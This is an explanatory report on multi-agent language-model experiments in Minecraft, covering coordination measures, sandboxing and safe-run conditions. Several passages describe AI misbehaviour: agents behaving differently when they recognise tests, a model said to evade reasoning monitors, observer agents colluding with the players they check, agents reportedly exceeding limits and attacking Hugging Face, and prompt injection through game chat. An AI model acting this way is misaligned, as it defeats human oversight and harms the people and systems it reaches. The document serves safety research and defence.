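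Alem generates a new world for every game, so agents can't memorise maps or specific joint tasks, but they can still use their general knowledge. In construction, agents have to gather materials, make tools, meet at a site and build together. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7 per cent of the available reward, while agents that had learned the game only by trial and error earned nothing. Tessera and colleagues suggest that knowledge from Gemini's earlier training gave it a limited advantage.

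Agents can also look things up, and the four Gemini players had a web search tool. Faldor and colleagues report that no game program made a network request and that the chat and the observing agent's report contain no mention of a web source. That makes outside help unlikely, but the search tool was separate from the game programs, so its own log would be the best evidence.

### Agreement between copies of one model

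Copies of a model may make matching choices without taking each other into account, as with the first messages to Ada. Suppose researchers ask pairs of agents to meet somewhere in a village, and 85 per cent of the pairs succeed after talking. If 80 per cent of pairs choose the same place when they cannot communicate, talking adds only five percentage points. If the researchers tested only pairs that could talk, the whole 85 per cent would look like coordination.

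Similarity also makes agents worse at checking each other. If four reviewers each miss a certain error 20 per cent of the time, all four will miss it in 0.16 per cent of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 20 per cent of cases when they are identical copies that always make the same mistakes. The rate for real copies will fall somewhere in between, because they receive different messages and have different memories.

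Almost every team in the table consists of copies of one model, so the results are a poor guide to how agents from different developers would coordinate. Alem's mixed teams are a useful start, but their agents all shared one harness and message format, which agents from different companies might not. Researchers could replace one member of a Minecraft team with another model and give that agent its own harness. If the team then failed to agree on roles, its earlier agreement had depended partly on its members being alike.

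### Riedl's test of whether a group is more than its parts

Similarity between agents is a handicap when they need to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk or see each other's numbers, and they don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

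Suppose the target is 500 and each of ten agents says 60, for a total of 600. If all ten then say 40, the total of 400 is too low, and the group can swing back and forth indefinitely. If only five of them change to 40, the total is exactly 500, so the agents do best when they react differently from one another.

Riedl tested whether such a group has properties that its members lack individually. The test is based on synergy, information that several sources provide together but not separately. For example, two farmers might each choose one of two fields at random, with a harvest that succeeds only if they choose different fields. Knowing one farmer's choice leaves the chance of success at one half, while knowing both choices determines the result.

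One of Riedl's measures applies this idea to the group's progress:

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) − Σ *I*(*X*<sub>k, now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>)

Here *V* is the group's error (the total minus the target), and *X*<sub>k</sub> is how far agent *k*'s number is from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. *S* is positive when the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what the agents provide separately. If the group's error provides 0.6 bits and each of ten agents provides 0.04, *S* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 bits. If each agent provides 0.1 bits, *S* is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 bits. *S* can be negative even for a group with real synergy, because the formula counts information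 that several agents share once for each agent.

Small samples can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's pattern but breaks the match between agents. A real score well above the shuffled ones suggests that the structure is not due to chance.

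The main experiment had 600 runs with GPT-4.1, divided equally between three sets of instructions. One explained only the game, one also gave each agent a personality, and one added advice to think about what the others might do. About 3.5 per cent of individual runs passed the test for synergy at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce, so this method shows little from a single short run. Combining the runs gives strong evidence of synergy under all three sets of instructions.

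A related measure, based on how well three agents together predict the group's next error, was clearly above zero only when agents were advised to think about others. The advice seems to have made the group more orderly, but the three versions did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Neither synergy nor overlap in what the agents contributed predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

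Riedl cites AgentVerse as an example of the claim that a team can be greater than the sum of its parts, but says the test does not show whether a team beats one agent. The test detects structure within a group, and a group could pass it yet fail the equal-budget comparison, which measures whether having the group was worthwhile. In an earlier set of 7,150 runs, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. This result isolates the burden of coordination better than MineCollab's does, because the task did not grow with the team.

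Tessera and colleagues used related statistics to check that Alem makes agents depend on each other. They measured how much better an agent's actions can be predicted with information about its teammates. The value was 0.31 in a version with teammates but no specialists or joint tasks, and 0.61 in full Alem on Easy. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so the results support the game's design but are not evidence about language models.

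Applying Riedl's test to a Minecraft colony would take extra care, because some events in the game affect every agent at once. If fifty agents run for shelter at dusk, their actions match even if none of them notices the others. Shifting each agent's record by whole game days would keep the effect of nightfall in the shuffled data, so only matching beyond what nightfall produces would count as a sign of coordination.

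### Goals that leave no reason to defect

Most of these tasks have a shared goal, so they cannot show whether an agent would give up an advantage of its own. Alem's joint tasks are optional, but they test only whether an agent trusts the others to turn up.

A farming task could create a real conflict between each agent's interest and the group's. Suppose researchers give four agents ten seeds each and tell each agent to finish with as much wheat as possible for itself. A seed planted in the agent's own plot yields one wheat. A seed planted in the common field yields two, which all four agents share equally. If everyone plants in the common field, each agent gets 20 wheat, compared with 10 if everyone plants privately. But if one agent plants privately while the other three use the common field, it gets 25 and they get 15 each, so planting in the common field would mean cooperating against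 self-interest.

Researchers could vary the private yield to see how large it must be before agents stop contributing, and whether promises in chat predict what they plant. *Agent Island* goes further with a game in which players may need allies but only one can win. Results from such a game can also mislead, because the agents have been told to compete. Betrayal there doesn't prove a selfish disposition, just as sharing sugar canes didn't prove generosity.

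### Human names for what agents do

Press reports often describe the agents in terms of human institutions. OODA Loop says that Project Sid's agents spread a religion and voted on tax reforms. *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu* (Üren, 2025) adds that some took the role of leader or priest and others used bribes to gain influence. Ámbito calls the outcome of Civ50 a bureaucracy, and Berliner Zeitung compares it to Germany without the fax machine.

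Words such as "bribe", "convert" and "bureaucracy" suggest motives that the records may not support. A bribe is a gift meant to change someone's decision, so to identify one, researchers would need evidence that the giver wanted a favour and that the recipient's decision depended on the gift. The count of converts to the religion was based on the words agents used and did not measure belief. "Bureaucracy" suggests rules that have become a burden, but a hospital might call labelled boxes and checks on delivery a safety procedure.

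A better method is to define the behaviour before reading the logs and then count it. For Civ50, researchers could measure the share of tasks that an agent began only after another agent's approval, and how many minutes it waited. Reviewers could classify the messages without knowing which experiment each came from. If approval preceded 40 per cent of tasks in Civ50 and 2 per cent in the Gemini run, that difference would be informative whatever the behaviour was called.

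### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because killing a teammate harms nobody outside the game. Minecraft is obviously an artificial setting, and some instructions make this more obvious. Faldor and colleagues told the Gemini agents not to exploit flaws in the environment "or of its evaluation", which told them they were being evaluated. The agents' honest corrections and the absence of detected cheating may be partly due to that reminder.

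Researchers could run the same team with and without the reminder, and with and without a statement that people will read the logs. If false reports became more common without these cues, the cues were improving the agents' conduct. They could also search the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested, although an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Neither method shows how the agents would act when the consequences are real. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in other work, for example by having the same agents divide up spreadsheet tasks where false reports would also save effort. Finding the same habits in both settings would make it less likely that they are specific to the game.

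### Teamwork as a result of training

Training may have rewarded agents for behaviour that no prompt asked for. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them messaging tools and encouraging them to reach objectives together. Brown said this kind of cooperation is very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

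The account does not specify which models had such training, but if GPT-6.1 Sol did, that might explain why Civ50's agents wrote to each other so readily and often. GPT-5.4's low coordination score in Alem could reflect a lack of practice with teammates more than a lasting limit on what such models can do.

A developer could separate these explanations by running the same colony with versions of a model from before and after its training with other agents. Outsiders can't do this, because successive public models differ in many ways at once. They could at least ask developers to publish whether a model has trained in groups, on what tasks, and what it was rewarded for. Rewarding the group's result could teach different habits from rewarding each agent's own contribution.

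Teamwork that agents learn in training is still real. It may matter more outside Minecraft, because training on many group tasks could produce habits that carry over to new ones. But it weakens the claim that agents left to themselves naturally form societies.

### The case for runs without a score

Civ50 and the larger Project Sid simulations are weak as controlled experiments, but they reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to score. The designer of a cooking benchmark, for example, would not normally count how often agents ask permission to remove grass, or whether they light torches for missing neighbours. *Project Sid* argues that many earlier simulations also restricted what could happen by making agents take turns, follow set workflows or use rigid message channels.

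Om Buddhdev, who runs Olam Labs, makes a similar case in Distractify's *Om Buddhdev*. He argues that a model's performance on an isolated task does not show how it will respond to other participants, recover from a mistake or keep cooperating when conditions change. His company builds such environments, so he has a commercial interest in this view, and the profile is uncritical. But Alem's results support the basic point, since GPT-5.4 played well but coordinated poorly. Faldor and colleagues add that a game lets researchers see every step a team takes before anyone trusts similar agents with real work.

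Running such colonies and reading their logs closely is worthwhile, but a striking episode is not a general finding, because people notice episodes that are unusual. Researchers have to test what one run suggests in new runs. Civ50's lost chicken, for instance, suggests that one small mishap can leave a colony with a lasting rule. Researchers could start twenty colonies of ten agents and, in ten colonies chosen at random, make the first thrown meal vanish. They would then count the rules and warnings about throwing food that each colony wrote over the next hour. If the other ten colonies wrote just as many, losing the meal was not the cause.

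## How safely such experiments can be run

Testing one idea about Civ50 with twenty colonies of ten agents would put two hundred agents on real computers. Researchers could undo whatever the agents did inside the game. For example, the server in the Gemini run saved the world every five minutes, so the researchers could have restored a burnt village from the last save. The computers running the agents are a bigger concern. They send the agents' commands into the game, but they may also hold files and passwords and have an internet connection, even if the game world itself is closed off.

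### The Gemini agents' programs and their machines

Faldor and colleagues call their Minecraft world sandboxed, which was largely true for the code that ran inside the game. A program could control only its own character and could not start other processes or write files. The researchers had also disabled cheat commands.

Programs may still have been able to reach the network, because they could load the built-in modules of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and some of those modules open network connections. None of the 2,839 programs in the whole session made a network request, but this does not show that a request would have failed.

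The agents had much more freedom. Each ran on its own cloud machine with web search, file editing and a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. They needed some of this access because they sent their programs to the game through a command-line tool, but a narrower tool that could only send programs would have done that job without a general shell. Web search seems to have contributed nothing to the win, so the researchers could probably have removed it without changing the result.

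Using dedicated machines limited the possible damage, because a bad command could not have deleted anyone's personal files. But dedicated machines would not have stopped an agent from reaching other computers over the internet. Understanding AI reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test went beyond their intended limits and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, organising themselves into teams unprompted.

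### What the Observer could and could not establish

Faldor and colleagues saved every program with its output, every chat message and the full server log. They could also watch the run on a live dashboard and pause or stop it at any time, though they never needed to. The team started a new program about every 35 seconds for more than a day. Nobody could have read every program as it ran, so the ability to pause or stop the run was useful only if something alerted a person to a problem in time.

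That was partly the job of the fifth agent, called the Observer. It checked the players' claims against the records, published a live report, and looked for specification gaming and made-up results. Its instructions were to leave the game unchanged and to intervene only if the environment failed, for instance if a tool broke. It therefore had no instruction to stop a player from misusing its cloud machine.

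Faldor and colleagues report that the run contained no safety incidents, according to the Observer and their own manual reviews. They do not define a safety incident, and they say elsewhere that they reviewed a sample of the logs. Suppose they read a random 300 of the 2,783 programs that came before the win. They would have had an 89 per cent chance of missing a single harmful program, and about a 5 per cent chance of missing all of them if there were 26. Sampling works well for estimating how often agents make a common mistake, but it can easily miss a single serious act.

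Their narrower claims, that no program made a network request or used a server command, are stronger because a computer can search every program for both. But such a search finds only what someone thought to look for. The records they describe also cover the game but not the shell commands and web searches on the cloud machines, where an agent was more likely to affect something outside the game.

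The Observer read far more than a person could, but it ran on the same model as the players, so it may have tended to miss the same things they did.

Google's safety report gives another reason for caution. As quoted in the blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, it says Google cannot rule out that the model, without extra safeguards, is approaching a level of stealth that might let it evade human oversight. The post also says that the model recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. A run without incidents is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model may know that it is being watched. Neither finding suggests that the players hid anything, and they publicly corrected two false announcements.

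Google's monitors, which check its agents' actions and written reasoning and alert a response team, would also suit such runs. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but it then does worse on hard tasks. Monitoring reasoning is therefore more promising for a 27-hour dragon hunt than for a simple job, because an agent that hid its reasoning would probably play worse.

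Researchers can test an observer before relying on it. They could add twenty false claims of success and a few forbidden commands to the logs of a practice run, then count how many the observer reports. They could also give the same logs to a model from another developer to see whether an observer from the same developer as the players misses more.

### Running MINDcraft on an ordinary computer

Many people run agents on their own computers with MINDcraft. In its repository, the developers warn users not to connect an agent that can write code to a public server, because the model then writes and executes programs on the user's computer. They add that the code is "sandboxed, but still vulnerable to injection attacks."

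In an injection attack, someone places text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. On a public Minecraft server, the text could be a chat message from any player. An agent limited to ready-made commands could do something foolish in the game, while one that writes code could run a harmful program on the researcher's computer. That computer typically holds access keys for paid language models, and an attacker could use those keys at the researcher's expense.

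MINDcraft leaves code-writing off by default, and the setting that turns it on has the word "insecure" in its name. The default is sensible, but anyone who repeats MineCollab's construction tasks has to turn code-writing on. MINDcraft's *Documentation* strongly recommends further layers of protection such as Docker containers, which separate a program from most of the computer it runs on.

An agent running in a container still needs network access to the game server and, unless the model runs locally, to the model's provider. It is safest to let the container connect only to those addresses. A private server also prevents most prompt injection, because strangers cannot write to the agent.

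### Other people in the game

Agents can also cause trouble for the people they play with. SlashGear's *Researchers Let AI Build Its Own Society And The Results Are Bizarre* calls Project Sid's agents rogue because they sometimes ignored players' requests, but an agent that walks away from a conversation does little harm.

Too much obedience could be worse. MINDcraft's agents can attack players and are instructed not to refuse requests, so a visitor could ask one to attack somebody else. Agents may also damage other players' property without being asked, much as the agent Bob in AgentVerse broke up a village library.

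These experiments also pose a privacy problem. The harness sends players' chat messages to the model, which often runs on a company's computers, and the researchers keep a copy in their logs. Players on a public server may not know this, and many Minecraft players are children.

Experiments with only agents can't show how agents treat people. Researchers can avoid most of the problems of including people by using a private server and adult volunteers who know that they are playing with agents and that the researchers will keep the chat. If an agent ruins somebody's house, the researchers can restore a saved copy of the world.

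### Publishing the software for a colony

Other researchers can repeat the Civ50 experiment because its software is public, but Tom's Hardware also tells its general readers that they can run their own swarms.

People with little experience can therefore run dozens of agents that write scripts and share a computer. Keeping them inside the game may be harder than it appears, since GPT agents in the contests with Claude reportedly searched for helpful source code. A user who starts fifty agents on a laptop to watch them farm may not have considered what else on the laptop the agents could find.

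Someone could also adapt the messaging, shared files and scripts to a harmful task. The extra danger is probably small, because Mineflayer and MINDcraft were already public and most of the ability comes from the model. Companies that sell access to models can also block abusive accounts, but they can't block people who run models themselves. The default settings matter more. If the software connected only to a local server and kept its agents in a container by default, it would protect most newcomers, and researchers could still repeat the experiment.

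### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Running an experiment on a secure machine prevents some harms, but it does not show whether the agents would be safe to use together elsewhere. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify the ways groups of AI systems can fail. They distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

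Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together to reach it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on US rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which require drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

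Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly. It occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, and it does not require violence. In the farming task, four agents that all planted privately would be in conflict, because each could have had more wheat. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

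Collusion can arise without any instruction to collude. Pricing algorithms, for example, can learn on their own that keeping prices high is profitable. When German petrol stations began to use such algorithms, their margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competitors.

Researchers can observe miscoordination directly in games where agents share a goal. Besides the church that its own builders tore down, White and colleagues show agents that searched hopelessly for spiders when they should have been sharing materials. Results from these games probably understate the problem, because few test mixed teams, which could fail as the two drivers did.

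The same games can't reveal conflict, because the agents have no separate interests. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models become more capable, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. A rising MineCollab score would therefore indicate progress on miscoordination, which was already the failure most likely to shrink.

Agents with a shared goal can still collude, but only against an outsider, and most of these games have none. In the Gemini run, the outsiders were the researchers and the Observer, which checked the players on the researchers' behalf. The players could have hidden a failed step or agreed on a false account, and the Observer could have covered for them. Hammond and colleagues warn that many safety methods use one AI system to check another and fail if the two cooperate. The run gave the agents an opportunity to cooperate in this way, but the researchers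 did not set out to test whether they would.

Even a good record of the messages might not settle the matter, because harmful collusion is difficult to separate from useful cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, describes this difficulty, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. In the Gemini run, a note telling teammates how to reach the dragon's crystals was useful cooperation, but a note telling them which claims the Observer rarely checks would have been a step towards collusion. Both notes help the team, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by counting messages or measuring how well agents coordinate. The reviewer would have to ask whom each note helps and whom it works against.

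### Whether studying cooperation helps misuse

Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, notes that understanding others makes it easier for an agent to deceive and manipulate them. The ability to make a binding promise also helps an agent make a credible threat. In Minecraft, an agent that knows its partner needs leather can offer to fetch some, or it can take all the cows first and demand diamonds. In its course text *7 Back-fire Risks*, the foundation says that a strong ability to influence others would make an AI system with bad goals much more dangerous.

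Some researchers who want to improve AI cooperation share the worry that AI systems could collude against their human overseers. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which turned a board game about alliances into a benchmark, aims to encourage rapid progress but says that nobody yet knows how to build cooperative skills without that risk.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the main counterargument, which is that research that makes agents better at both threats and agreements may do more good than harm overall. If everyone gets better at making threats, the gains should largely cancel out because each side can also resist better, whereas all sides gain when everyone gets better at finding agreements. People also have a reason to help others become better partners, but not to help them make better threats.

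This argument depends on the skills spreading fairly evenly. It works for two companies whose agents negotiate with each other, but much less well for a team of agents and the people who supervise them, because better coordination among the agents does not make the people better at checking their work. In that case, the harmful gains would cancel out only if oversight improved at the same pace.

Defenders of the Minecraft experiments can also point out that AI companies are developing these abilities anyway. OpenAI already trains some models alongside other agents, so outsiders who test the finished models add little to what those models can do and may find problems that the company missed.

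That is a good defence of observing existing models, but it covers less of the work that improves them. White and colleagues trained a small model on a larger one's successful runs at tasks such as baking cakes together, which is harmless in itself. But the same method applied to hundreds of varied group tasks could produce general habits of teamwork, including in models that anyone can download and use without supervision.

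The foundation distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, which can help researchers choose projects. It calls for measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a skill. Researchers could create one by rerunning AgentVerse's book task with a ban on damaging the library and scoring the damage as well as the books. This test would teach them a good deal about how agents use their abilities while doing little to increase those abilities. A leaderboard that rewards only the number of books would encourage developers to produce better teams without checking whom those teams harm.

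### Conditions for a low-risk run

How much protection a run needs depends mainly on what the agents can do outside the game. VillagerAgent's agents choose from a fixed list of game functions, so a private server and a spending limit would cover most of the risk. A group that wants to repeat Civ50 with ten agents that write their own code should meet stricter conditions:

1. Run the agents on separate machines or in containers that hold no personal files, with model keys that have a low spending limit. MINDcraft otherwise runs the model's code on the user's own computer.
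2. Block every network connection except those to the game server and the model provider, and test the block before the run. The Gemini agents' good record shows only that their game programs made no requests.
3. Replace the general shell and web search with a tool that passes programs to the game, and supply the Mineflayer documentation as files. The Gemini team made no visible use of the web.
4. Play on a private server, and admit only adults who have agreed to take part. This keeps out strangers who might inject instructions, and it protects players who have not agreed to be research subjects.
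5. Record everything the agents do on their machines as well as in the game, and store the records where the agents cannot change them. The records that Faldor and colleagues describe cover only the game.
6. Search all the records automatically for forbidden actions, and have a model from a different developer look for the rest. Plant some violations beforehand to measure how many this model finds, because a sample read by people can easily miss a single serious act.
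7. Make the run pause by itself when an agent attempts a forbidden action, and end at a fixed time or cost. A person cannot keep up with a new program every 35 seconds.
8. Tell the agents whose property they must leave alone, and count the damage they do. A score for the finished item would have treated AgentVerse's ruined library as a success.
9. Publish the software with code-writing switched off and connections limited to a local server. Decide separately whether to publish successful runs as training data, since those can make other models better at teamwork.
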